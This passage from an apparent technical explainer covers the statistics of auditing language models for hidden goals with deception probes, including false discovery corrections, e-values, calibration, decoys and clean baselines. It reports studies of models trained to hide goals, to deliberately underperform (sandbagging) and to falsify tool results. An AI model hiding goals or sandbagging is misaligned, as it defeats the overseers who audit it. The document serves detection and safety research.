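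The 40 scores contain much less information than 40 independent scores would. If each score has a variance of 1, the formula for the variance of an average gives 0.8 + 0.2/40, or 0.805, for the average of all 40, which is equivalent to averaging about 1.24 independent scores.

Llama's false confessions show a similar pattern in real answers. Cooney and colleagues asked 40 questions about each AuditBench trait. The model said yes to 8 of the 40 about protecting animals, 8 about inventing citations, 8 about flattering Anthropic's researchers and 7 about promoting itself. The similar counts suggest a general tendency to say yes to certain kinds of question. An auditor who had asked only about animals might have thought the 8 answers corroborated one another.

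However, probes don't always score paraphrases alike. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an honesty direction that separated honest from dishonest answers almost perfectly on the original questions. Its AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, barely above chance, on held-out questions paraphrased by replacing words, changing sentence structure, or translating into another language and back. A probe can therefore lose its ability to separate honest from dishonest answers when the wording changes, but the experiment doesn't show whether its original errors disappear too. If they remain, paraphrases will repeat the false flags while losing the correct ones.

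Paraphrases of a claim can share an error, so it is safer to count them as one finding. To look for a shared error, the auditor can change the claim's meaning but keep its subject and style. If the scan flags both "this model favors one country's interests" and "this model treats every country's interests alike", the probe is probably reacting to the subject. The next section covers statistical corrections for tests that depend on one another.

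## Which statistical corrections limit false flags, and what do they cost?

A threshold with a 1% false positive rate produces about 50 false flags on a list of 5,000 candidates. Statistical corrections reduce this number by tightening the threshold as the list grows. The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false flag in the scan. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false flags among all flags, counted as zero when the scan flags nothing.

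Both use p-values, such as the conformal p-values described earlier. Neither can remove systematic errors, which make the p-values too small for some propositions that should not be flagged.

### Two corrections on one short list

Suppose an auditor tests ten candidates and will accept an error rate of 10%. The table shows the six smallest p-values, and the other four are above 0.3.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
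|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.240 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

With no correction, the scan would flag the five candidates with p-values of 0.1 or less.

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate by the number of candidates, so a candidate is flagged only if its p-value is at most 0.1/10, or 0.01. Two of the ten candidates meet that threshold. Each candidate that should not be flagged has at most a 1% chance of being flagged. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any false flag among the ten is at most 10%. This bound holds even if the test results are dependent.

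Benjamini–Hochberg works as follows, for m candidates and a target rate q.

1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the candidate at rank k a limit of k × q/m.
3. Find the last rank at which the p-value is within its limit.
4. Flag that candidate and every candidate with a smaller p-value.

Here the last such rank is 4, so the scan flags four candidates, including the third, even though its p-value exceeds its own limit.

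The procedure in effect estimates what share of flags are false at each possible threshold. At a threshold of 0.038, ten innocent candidates would produce 0.38 false flags on average. The scan flags four candidates at that threshold, so the estimated share is 0.38/4, or 9.5%. Including the fifth candidate would raise the estimate to 0.7/5, or 14%, which is above the target.

### When p-values depend on one another

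Benjamini–Hochberg needs an assumption about how the p-values depend on each other. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) summarises earlier proofs that the procedure controls the false discovery rate if the p-values are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence. Under this kind of dependence, a higher p-value for a proposition that should not be flagged never makes high p-values elsewhere less likely.

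Conformal p-values are never fully independent, because they all depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues proved that this creates only a kind of positive dependence under which Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate on average over calibration sets.

The same sharing does invalidate some other tests. For example, an auditor could test whether the model is hiding anything on the list at all by using Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of all the p-values. Bates and colleagues showed that with three times as many candidates as calibration examples, a Fisher test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate has a 20.5% rate instead. By their formula, the rate would be about 25% with 5,000 candidates and 1,000 calibration examples.

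Their proof for Benjamini–Hochberg also assumes that the candidates' own scores are independent, but the scores of paraphrases of one claim are not. Scores may even be negatively dependent if the list includes both a claim and its opposite, because a probe that scores one high may score the other low.

Wang and Ramdas show that for p-values with arbitrary dependence, the false discovery rate under Benjamini–Hochberg can be as high as the target multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of candidates. For 5,000 candidates this factor is about 9.1, so a scan with a 10% target could have a false discovery rate as high as 91%. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure guards against this by dividing the target by the same factor, so the auditor would run Benjamini–Hochberg at 1.1%. Few real lists would come close to the worst case, but an auditor who wants a guarantee without studying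 the dependence has to use the stricter target.

### How many hidden propositions the corrections miss

The next table applies the corrections to the earlier example, in which 5 of the 5,000 candidates are hidden and the detector catches 73.2% of hidden propositions at a 1% false positive rate. The calculations assume the same normal distributions, independent scores and exact p-values.

| Rule | Hidden propositions flagged (of 5) | Innocent propositions flagged |
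|---|---|---|
| 1% threshold, no correction | 3.7 | 50 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The corrections remove nearly all the false flags, but also most of the correct ones. Benjamini–Hochberg does little better than Bonferroni because its p-value thresholds loosen only when many candidates have small p-values, and this model has only five hidden propositions.

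In the Benjamini–Hochberg row, the false discovery rate is 10%, even though 0.2 false flags out of a total of 1.0 is 20%. The rate is the average share of false flags per scan, counting a scan with no flags as zero, and about 45% of these scans would flag nothing. Among the scans that flag something, the average share is about 18%.

A less strict correction doesn't help much if the auditor wants to avoid every false flag. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, with conformal methods, no correction can control the family-wise error rate much better than Bonferroni, because the tests become nearly independent as the calibration set grows. For independent tests, the exact per-test limit would be 0.0000103, compared with Bonferroni's 0.00001.

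An auditor who can check flags easily could instead accept a higher false discovery rate. At a target of 50%, Benjamini–Hochberg would flag about 2 of the 5 hidden propositions.

Corrections also affect whether a longer list is worthwhile. The next table assumes a single hidden fact and uses the same detector and invented coverage figures as before.

| Length of list | Coverage | Chance of finding the fact, no correction | Chance of finding it, Bonferroni at 5% |
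|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% | 33% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 44% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 75% | 55% | 5% |

Adding candidates makes the list more likely to contain the fact, but it also makes the Bonferroni threshold so strict that the auditor is less likely to find it.

The auditor can avoid most of this loss by dividing the 5% error rate unequally among the candidates. If the 100 most plausible candidates share half of it and the other 9,900 share the rest, the scan of 10,000 finds the fact 15% of the time instead of 5%. The auditor has to choose the division before seeing any scores.

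### How many calibration examples a long list needs

The calculations above assume that p-values can be as small as the corrections require, but with n calibration examples, a conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). Malekpouri and Lotfi (2026), in *What Conformal Selection Can Certify in CRISPR Off-Target Design*, work out what this means for Benjamini–Hochberg. A candidate's limit at rank k is kq/m, so k candidates can pass together only if

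n + 1 ≥ m/(kq).

For 5,000 candidates, the requirements are as follows.

| Rule | Largest p-value that passes | Innocent calibration examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni at 5% | 0.00001 | 99,999 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%, one candidate alone | 0.00002 | 49,999 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%, ten candidates together | 0.0002 | 4,999 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 50%, one candidate alone | 0.0001 | 9,999 |

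With 999 calibration examples and a 10% target, the scan reports either at least 50 candidates or none. If a model is hiding five things, the scan would almost always report none, however good the probe is.

Malekpouri and Lotfi encountered this problem in gene editing. Software proposes thousands of guide RNAs, which direct the editing enzyme to its target, and researchers want to be confident that most of the guides they accept are safe. Accepting even one guide from a pool of 2,000 at a 10% error rate would require laboratory results for 19,999 guides, but the public dataset they used has results for ten. When they tried the method on those ten, it accepted no guides in at least 96.7% of random splits.

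An ordinary threshold tuned on calibration data accepted about twice as many guides as the corrected method and exceeded the target error rate in 37–47% of splits. When it was restricted to accepting the same number of guides, the two had identical error rates. Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg likewise set how far down the ranking a probe scan accepts candidates. They don't change the order of the candidates, so they can't make a weak probe more accurate.

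Randomising p-values removes their minimum, but the auditor still needs enough calibration data. A candidate that scores above all 999 calibration examples normally gets a p-value of 0.001. The auditor can instead draw its p-value at random between 0 and 0.001. *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (Deng and Fu, 2026) proves that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate when each candidate gets its own independent draw, provided that the innocent candidates are exchangeable with the calibration examples. But if only one candidate scored above all the calibration examples, it would need a draw below 0.00002, which happens 2% of the time, so whether the scan flagged it would depend mostly on luck.

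Deng and Fu show that giving the smallest random draws to the highest-scoring candidates can break the guarantee, even with only two candidates. They conclude that randomisation can't generally replace a larger calibration set.

Collecting 49,999 propositions that resemble the candidates and that the model is certainly not hiding would be very hard, as explained earlier. It may be easier to shorten the list by merging paraphrases. If the 5,000 candidates are 125 claims in 40 wordings each, the auditor can average each claim's 40 scores and treat the claim as one candidate. A lone discovery at 10% then needs 1,249 calibration claims, each also averaged over 40 wordings.

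### E-values

An e-value is an alternative to a p-value, and a larger e-value is stronger evidence that a proposition is not innocent. It can be zero or any positive number, as long as its average for an innocent proposition is at most 1. It can be thought of as the amount an auditor ends up with after betting $1 that a proposition is not innocent, at odds that give no expected profit if the proposition is innocent. Ending up with $1,000 is strong evidence, because an innocent proposition would produce that much at most one time in 1,000.

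Wang and Ramdas adapted Benjamini–Hochberg to e-values and called the result e-BH. The auditor ranks the m candidates from the largest e-value to the smallest and finds the last rank k at which

e-value at rank k ≥ m/(kq).

The scan ranks candidates by e-value and flags all those up to the last rank that meets its threshold. With 5,000 candidates and a 10% false discovery rate target, a candidate flagged alone needs an e-value of at least 50,000. If ten are flagged together, each needs at least 5,000.

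This rule controls the false discovery rate under any dependence among the e-values. Suppose the scan flags R candidates. Each has an e-value of at least m/(qR), so 1/R is at most q/m times that e-value. Each false flag adds 1/R to the share of flags that are false, so that share is at most q/m times the sum of all the innocent propositions' e-values. Each of those e-values averages at most 1, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms depend on one another. The sum therefore averages at most m, and the expected share of false flags is at most q.

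However, e-values often provide weaker evidence than p-values. An auditor who has only p-values can convert them with a formula such as e = 1/(2√p). With this formula, an e-value of 50,000 requires a p-value of one in 10 billion, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg requires a p-value of 0.00002.

An auditor can also compute e-values directly from the calibration scores. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) describes e-values of this kind with which e-BH flags exactly the same candidates as Benjamini–Hochberg with conformal p-values. They would therefore not reduce the number of calibration examples an auditor needs.

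E-values are more useful for combining evidence. The average of several e-values is always an e-value, so an auditor can average the e-values for 40 paraphrases without knowing how their errors are related. Under certain conditions the auditor can also multiply them, which makes the evidence grow much faster.

### Testing behaviours with fresh outputs

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, used e-values to test hypotheses about language and image models. Their hypotheses concerned visible behaviour, not hidden beliefs. A language model agent looked for patterns in five tasks:

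- when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English
- when it answers without hedging
- when it draws cats of a particular colour disproportionately often
- when it draws too many right-handed people
- when it correctly draws the mirror image of a pattern.

Madras and colleagues had no answer key, so they retested each reported behaviour with 100 new queries and estimated the false discovery rate from the results. They tried five existing search methods, including the type of investigator agent used in AuditBench. The methods' false discovery rates, averaged across tasks, ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95. On the text tasks, the rate was 0.93 for asking the model about its own behaviour and 0.27 for the investigator agent.

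They then spent half the query budget finding hypotheses and the other half testing them with new queries, and applied e-BH at 10% to the results. The false discovery rates fell to around the target, but the searches made 36% fewer true discoveries on average for the same number of queries. On the text tasks, the investigator agent's false discovery rate fell from 0.27 to 0.02, and its true discoveries fell from 4.0 to 3.0 per run.

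Part of the loss comes from having to fix the number of hypotheses, m, in advance, because the proof above requires m to be a constant. Suppose an auditor adds candidates only until one has a large e-value. The list may then be short because a proposition that shouldn't be flagged got a large e-value by chance, and dividing by that short length would make the chance result look more convincing. The safe choice is to set m to the largest number of hypotheses the budget allows. If the budget allows 100 and the auditor tests only 25, every e-value needs to be four times as large as it would if m were 25.

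Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, uses the actual number. To make this safe, it limits how the results can influence the search. DISCO stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value reaches a preset ceiling or after a preset number of rounds. The agent that chooses what to test next sees the broad range each e-value falls in, but not the exact value or the model's outputs. A small adjustment to the target rate accounts for the remaining influence.

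DISCO made an average of 7.1 true discoveries per run on the text tasks and 6.9 on the image tasks, compared with 4.4 and 4.1 for a similar method that fixes the number in advance. Both methods had estimated false discovery rates of about 1% or less. The version of DISCO's guarantee used in these experiments holds with a probability of about 97%.

One comparison in the paper suggests that false discoveries would be harder to limit in audits for hidden goals than in the five tasks. A simpler rule, which accepts any hypothesis whose e-value passes a fixed limit regardless of how many the agent tests, also produced very few false discoveries on those tasks. But it exceeded its target false discovery rate in a simulation where few of the tested behaviours were real. A brainstormed list of hidden goals is much more like the simulation, because few of the goals on it are likely to be real.

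### Why rerunning a probe adds no evidence

Madras and colleagues could multiply e-values across rounds because each round used fresh outputs from the model. When the null hypothesis is true, if each e-value averages at most 1 regardless of earlier results, so does the product. Eight rounds with an e-value of 4 each give a product of more than 65,000, which is enough to flag one candidate out of 5,000 even if no others are flagged.

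Running a probe eight times on the same sentence and multiplying the e-values would also turn an e-value of 4 into about 65,000, but the repeat runs would add no evidence because the score would be the same each time.

Rewording the sentence gives a new score that isn't independent of the first. Suppose, as before, that the wordings of an innocent claim share 80% of their variance. If one wording crosses a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, another wording has about a 37% chance of crossing it too. After that first crossing, a second e-value based on the new score would average well over 1, so multiplying the two would no longer be valid. Sampling new replies to the same question has the same problem if the probe reacts to the question's subject. Averaging the e-values is still valid, but the average can't exceed the largest of them.

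An auditor can still combine the two methods. The probe narrows 5,000 candidates to 54, and the auditor then tests those 54 for visible behaviour with fresh outputs. The fresh outputs did not affect which candidates were selected, so the correction only has to cover 54 tests. A single discovery at 10% needs an e-value of 540. Five rounds with an e-value of 4 each would exceed that, because they multiply to 1,024. This works only for hidden goals that affect what the model does in the tests.

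### Choosing among probes

Auditors add to the multiple testing from a long candidate list if they also try several probes, layers or prompts and report whichever gives the most interesting result.

For *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, researchers trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the training facts, the layer and the tokens the probe reads. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the layer explained only 2.7%. The figures for Llama 3.3 70B were 71.0% and 5.8%. The researchers compared only three layers of Gemma, so the layer's small share doesn't contradict the earlier finding that probes in early layers can fail on negated statements.

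A standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 on ten deception datasets. The single best probe, chosen on separate validation examples, averaged 0.721. Picking the best of 16 specialised probes for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. Some of that last gain is real, because different probes suit different lies, and the rest is due to chance.

To test how stable the choice was, they split each dataset in half, picked the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, and was in the top three 67% of the time. An auditor who picks a probe this way should therefore expect it to be better than most, but not as good as it looked on the data used to choose it.

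Testing probes on old datasets before an audit affects only how accurate the auditor expects the probe to be, but testing them on the audit list also adds false flags. If an auditor ran 16 probes with independent errors, each with a 1% false positive rate, and accepted a flag from any of them, about 15% of innocent propositions would be flagged, or about 740 on the list of 5,000.

The errors would not be fully independent. Six of the 16 probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, had scores that correlated at 0.84 or higher. This correlation reduces the number of extra false flags, but it also makes agreement among the six little stronger as evidence than a flag from one.

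An auditor can allow for both effects by treating the 16 probes as one detector. The auditor puts the probes' scores on a common scale, then takes the highest of the 16 for each candidate and each calibration example. Innocent propositions then have as many chances to score high in calibration as in the audit, so the p-values are valid under the usual condition that the calibration examples resemble the innocent candidates.

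Running every probe and keeping the one that flags the most candidates can produce too many false flags. Bai and Jin (2024), in *Optimized Conformal Selection*, explain that this favours a probe whose calibration scores happen to be low compared with its scores on the list, which makes the p-values too small. In their experiments, the false discovery rate went far above its target. The simplest solution is to choose the probe using data that isn't used again in the audit.

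Bai and Jin also developed a method for choosing the score function on the same data used for calibration. For each candidate, it uses a rule under which reordering the candidate and the calibration examples would not change the choice. It then sets a separate threshold for each candidate to account for the dependence this creates. This could suit an auditor with too few innocent examples to set some aside.

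### Adding candidates after seeing the results

Auditors often think of new candidates after seeing which ones the scan flagged. Benjamini–Hochberg doesn't allow for this, because it requires every p-value before any limit can be set. If the auditor in the short example added ten more candidates, all with large p-values, every limit would halve. The fourth candidate's p-value of 0.038 would then exceed its limit, and the scan would flag two candidates instead of four.

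Auditors who delete unpromising candidates after seeing the scores can easily inflate the rate of false flags without meaning to. Wang and Ramdas give a correction for e-BH that works however the auditor chooses which candidates to keep. The auditor multiplies the target rate by the share of the list that remains. Someone who keeps 100 of 5,000 candidates has to run e-BH at 0.2% instead of 10%, so a lone discovery still needs an e-value of 50,000.

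*On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2015) presents procedures for lists that grow. The auditor tests candidates one at a time and decides on each before seeing the next. Halving the p-value threshold for each new candidate is a simple way to control the family-wise error rate, but at an overall rate of 5%, the tenth candidate would need a p-value below about 0.00005 to be flagged.

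Their procedure LOND is more forgiving. The auditor first chooses a series of numbers β₁, β₂, β₃ and so on that add up to the target false discovery rate. The limit for candidate i is then

βᵢ × (1 + number of flags so far).

For a 10% target, the auditor could use βᵢ = 0.061/i². The hundredth candidate is then flagged only if its p-value is at most about 0.000006 when there have been no earlier flags, or 0.00003 when there have been four. A related procedure, LORD, restarts the series after each flag, so the limit for the next candidate is 0.061 again.

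Both procedures work better when the auditor tests the most plausible candidates first. They also assume that the chance of a false flag stays within the current limit, whatever was flagged earlier. That may not hold when the auditor follows up a flag with similar propositions, since a probe that wrongly flagged "this model favours one country's interests" may well flag "this model favours one country's companies" too. Javanmard and Montanari offer a stricter version of LOND that allows any dependence between p-values.

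A simpler option is to treat the added propositions as a second scan, with its own target rate and fresh calibration examples. The share of false flags in the two scans combined is never more than the sum of the shares in each, so two scans that each have a 5% false discovery rate have a combined rate of at most 10%. The fresh examples have to resemble the added propositions, including in whatever feature of the first flag prompted the auditor to add those propositions.

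## How much should a flagged proposition change an auditor's mind?

Statistical corrections limit the number of false flags in a whole scan, but the auditor still has to decide what to do about each flag, which depends on the probability that the model is hiding that proposition. Bayes' rule gives this probability from how likely it was before the scan that the model was hiding the proposition, and how much more often the detector flags hidden propositions than others.

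### Updating the odds

The calculation is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 1 in 20, for example, is odds of 1/19. Then

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × TPR / FPR.

A flag multiplies a candidate's odds by the likelihood ratio, TPR/FPR. In the example of 5,000 candidates, this ratio is 73.2%/1%, or about 73. A candidate with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 therefore has odds of 73.2/999, or 0.073, after the flag. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, 0.073/1.073, or 6.8%. This equals the precision of the whole scan, because 5 hidden propositions among 5,000 candidates is also 1 in 1,000.

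| Probability before the flag | Probability after the flag |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 1.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 43% |
| 1 in 20 | 79% |
| 1 in 2 | 98.7% |

*Who Wrote This?* (2026), an article about software that detects AI-written essays, warns that readers tend to take a score of "98% AI" as the probability that an AI wrote the essay, although that probability also depends on how common AI-written essays are. A probe's output can mislead an auditor in the same way. Suppose a logistic-regression probe, trained on equal numbers of lies and honest answers, gives a denial a 98% probability of being a lie. If the probe's probabilities are accurate on data like its training set, 98% means odds of 49 to 1 there. Since the odds were even before the probe was applied, the likelihood ratio is 49. If the denial instead had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a lie before the scan, the same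 likelihood ratio raises that probability to 4.7%.

### Why the reason for testing a proposition matters

Suppose two auditors use the same probe and get the same score, which flags "this model favours one country's interests". The first tested the proposition because some training documents looked suspicious, and beforehand gave it a 1 in 20 chance of being true. The second took it from a brainstormed list, had no particular reason to suspect it, and gave it a 1 in 1,000 chance. After the flag, the first auditor should think the proposition is probably true (79%), and the second should think it is probably false (6.8%).

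The length of the list doesn't directly affect either figure. If the first auditor also scans 4,999 other candidates, the evidence about this one is unchanged and its probability is still 79%. Long lists have low precision because most of their entries start with low probabilities.

The reason for thinking a proposition likely has to be independent of the flag. After a proposition is flagged, an auditor can easily think of reasons why it might be true, but such reasons would be just as easy to find for a false positive. Writing down the starting probabilities before the scan is safer. These probabilities should also add up to a believable number of hidden propositions. An auditor who gives each of 5,000 candidates a 1 in 20 chance is predicting that the model hides about 250.

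Mistaken expectations can outweigh good evidence. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. A second team had to identify those two, and could compare each of the five with a smaller model it knew to be honest. One of the five was a copy of that smaller model, padded with layers that do nothing to make it look larger. The auditors expected it to be more capable than the smaller model, became suspicious when it wasn't, and put the probability that it was deliberately underperforming at 95%. They also gave the other two honest models more than 90%, and gave one of the two that were underperforming only 25%. The researchers think these stated probabilities were probably exaggerated.

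### How strong real flags are

The likelihood ratio of 73 comes from role-played lies, and flags on trained-in secrets have usually been weaker evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of their eight model organisms, allowing a false positive rate of at most 2% on that model's honest denials. For five of the organisms, the next table gives the share of lies the probe caught and how strong the evidence from a flag would be.

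| What the model hides | Lies flagged | Likelihood ratio | From 1 in 1,000 | From 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering customers to Bird Labs | 94% | 47 | 4.5% | 71% |
| Protecting animals | 50% | 25 | 2.4% | 57% |
| A belief that the user is male | 25% | 12.5 | 1.2% | 40% |
| Promoting itself | 17% | 8.5 | 0.8% | 31% |
| Underperforming at maths | 5% | 2.5 | 0.2% | 12% |

The actual false positive rates were 0.7–1.8%, so the true ratios are somewhat higher. An auditor who doesn't know which of these secrets a real one would resemble can use the average true positive rate across all eight organisms, which is 40% and gives a likelihood ratio of 20. A flag would then raise a candidate's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 2%, or from 1 in 20 to 51%.

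How far a score exceeds the threshold also matters. The factor of 73 is an average over all flagged scores. With the normal distributions assumed earlier, a score that just crosses the threshold multiplies the odds by 12, and one that is 3 standard deviations above the innocent mean multiplies them by 90.

With real scores, a stricter threshold can make a flag weaker evidence. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on AI agents that falsified information while using tools. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs at a 1% false positive rate and 56.8% at 2%. A flag therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 19 at the stricter threshold and 28 at the looser one. The scores of 37.9% of the deceptive runs and 1% of the innocent turns fell between the two thresholds, so a score in that range had a likelihood ratio of about 38, twice that of a higher score. These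 ratios are rough, because the benchmark counts deception by the run and false positives by the turn.

### A second test

An auditor can retest the flagged candidates with a different method. Suppose the second test has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 16. If its errors are independent of the probe's, passing it raises the odds that a flag is correct from 0.073 to 1.17, a probability of 54%. In the example, 2.9 of the 3.7 correct flags and 2.5 of the 50 false ones pass the second test.

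The result is much worse if some false flags have a cause that also fools the second test.

| False flags with a cause that fools both tests | Correct flags left | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 2.5 | 54% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 7.2 | 29% |
| 50% | 2.9 | 26.2 | 10% |
| All | 2.9 | 50 | 5.5% |

In the last row, the second test slightly lowers precision because it rejects some hidden propositions and no innocent ones. Improving the second test without reducing the errors it shares with the first would hardly help. If half the false flags pass both tests, precision would be only 13% even if the second test made no other mistakes.

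The relevant false positive rate for the second test is therefore its rate on innocent propositions that the probe has already flagged, not its usual rate. To measure this, the auditor needs a set of the probe's false positives. If the probe wrongly flags 1% of innocent propositions, running it on 1,000 of them would produce about 10.

Two methods that read the same activations are especially likely to share errors. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave an activation oracle the same denials as their probe and asked it whether the model had answered truthfully. At the 2% threshold, the oracle caught 92% of one model's lies about believing the user to be female, while the probe caught 48%. On the model that underperforms at maths, the oracle caught 6% and the probe caught 5%. The oracle adds information about some secrets, but both methods miss nearly all of the second model's lies. An auditor would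 have to check separately whether the methods also flag the same honest denials, because shared misses don't prove that they do.

An auditor can also base a second test on the subject of the flagged proposition. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave each model organism a task related to its goal, such as a maths problem, then asked about the goal in the next turn. The probe's AUROC rose for all eight organisms, including from 0.63 to 0.93 for the one that underperforms at maths. They counted a denial as a lie only if the model had just shown the hidden behaviour, so an auditor who fails to trigger the behaviour shouldn't expect the same improvement. The second test also uses the same kind of probe as the first, so it could repeat the first test's false flags.

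### Decoys

A decoy is a proposition that resembles the flagged one but that the auditor knows should not be flagged. The control questions that Cooney and colleagues wrote about the user's age and hair colour can serve as decoys for a flag on the user's gender. If the scan also flags denials given in answer to those questions, the probe is probably reacting to questions about the user in general.

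An auditor can use decoys to estimate the false positive rate for the flagged proposition's subject, which can be far from the average for the list. If the scan flags 10 of 20 decoys, that rate is about 50%. The likelihood ratio is then at most about 2, even if the probe flags every lie, so a candidate with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 rises only to about 0.2%. If the scan flags none of 20 independent decoys, the rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 independent decoys with no flags.

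Decoys work best when they match the flagged proposition closely. Hollinsworth and colleagues used other model organisms' hidden goals as decoys, so the honest answers were also denials of hidden goals. Their Bird Labs model allows an even closer match, because it has its goal only when the system prompt says that the user is a business customer. When the prompt described a free user, the same denial was honest, and the probe flagged just 2% of the time. But these denials still tended to score above honest denials of other goals, with an AUROC of 0.745. Comparing this goal only with decoys about other goals would therefore have made it look somewhat suspicious even when the model didn't have it.

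Too narrow a set of comparison examples can also make an honest model look suspicious. In the game run by Taylor and colleagues, the auditors compared deception-probe scores with scores from a small set of harmless conversations, and one honest model's scores looked high. The difference disappeared when the researchers later used the larger, more varied Alpaca collection for comparison.

### Comparing with a clean version of the model

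An auditor who suspects that a particular stage of training gave the model a hidden goal can run the same scan on a version from before that stage. If the scan flags a proposition in both versions, the cause is probably something other than the new goal. This comparison removes more false flags when more of the probe's errors recur across versions. If 80% of the 50 false flags in the example also appear in the earlier version, discarding them leaves 10, and precision rises from 6.8% to 27%.

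The same comparison works with answers instead of probe scores. The auditing-game replica that Cooney and colleagues questioned made four confessions, two of which ordinary Llama 3.3 70B also made. Discarding those two leaves a true confession, that the replica would exploit a new reward-model bias if told about one, and a false one, that it had a secret objective to take over the world. The comparison could not remove the false one because it appeared only after the extra training.

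This method works only if the comparison version lacks the goal. If the goal arose earlier in training, both versions have it and the auditor will discard a correct flag. Training can also move the truth direction, so the auditor should train and calibrate a separate probe for each version.

A different model is a poor baseline. The auditors in the game could compare the suspects only with the smaller honest model, because the rules forbade them to work out which models the suspects came from. They tried prompts that might bring out hidden abilities, but Taylor and colleagues found that honest models naturally improved with different prompts, which made the comparison misleading. Two of the five models also had a harmless habit of overusing double negatives, which set off the deception probes. The auditors could see this happening but had no clean way to correct for it. Comparing each model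 with a version from before it learned the habit wouldn't have solved this either, because the earlier version would have lacked the habit.

### Randomised baselines

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) instead recommends a comparison with a network that cannot contain what the researcher is looking for. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis without a correction for multiple testing found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

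To apply the idea to a probe, a researcher randomises the network's weights many times and trains a new probe on each random network. The researcher then computes a p-value for the real probe's accuracy in the same way as for a candidate's score, using the random networks' results as the calibration set. The paper ran this test with 100 random copies of BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer of the real model told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on random networks, which could still use the words in the reviews.

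An auditor can use this test to check whether a truth probe relies on anything the model learned. To check a particular flag, the auditor could retrain the probe many times with the "true" and "false" labels shuffled and score the flagged proposition with each version. If the proposition often stands out from the list as much as it did with the original probe, it may have been flagged because of its unusual wording.

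The paper calls passing this kind of test a low bar. A probe that detects what is commonly believed, instead of what the model believes, would pass easily, because a random network contains no information about either. The paper also exempts exploratory work that produces hypotheses for later testing, and some audits use scans for that purpose.

### Testing what the proposition predicts

If a model has a hidden goal or belief, that goal or belief should affect what the model does. An auditor can test for such effects without asking about the secret, so a behavioural test is less likely to share the probe's errors. Cooney and colleagues ran tests like this on models they had trained to believe that the user was a woman or a man. One task was to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, where the form of the verb depends on the speaker's gender. On tasks outside its training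 data, the version built on Qwen 3.6 27B assumed the gender from its training 78% of the time, in either its reasoning or its answer.

Suppose a clean model would assume that the user is a woman in 20% of such tasks (an invented figure). Each time the suspect model does so, the odds that it holds the belief increase by a factor of 78/20, or 3.9. If it did so in three tasks out of three, the probability that it believes the flagged proposition would rise from 6.8% to 81%, provided the tasks differ enough for the results to be independent.

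Behavioural tests have false positives too. In the second phase of their game, Taylor and colleagues let the auditors train each suspect model on one correct solution, expecting that a model hiding its ability would improve sharply. This exposed the underperformer the auditors had missed, and their suspicion of one honest model fell from 91% to 49%. But another honest model improved by 10 percentage points on a science test and stayed under suspicion, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly.

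A positive result may also reflect a habit instead of a belief. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may understand that whining misleads its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. The owner could test this by being plainly sceptical and seeing whether the dog gives up. They suggest similar experiments on models, changing what the model has reason to believe and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

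### Leads and confident claims

How high the probability has to be depends on what the auditor will use it for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. Under the "weak hope", a detector is one of many auditing tools and only has to point investigators in useful directions. It can do this even if it detects something that tends to accompany lying, such as general misbehaviour, instead of lying itself. Under the "strong hope", a detector supports confident claims about what a model believes, and their example of such a claim requires a probability of at least 95%.

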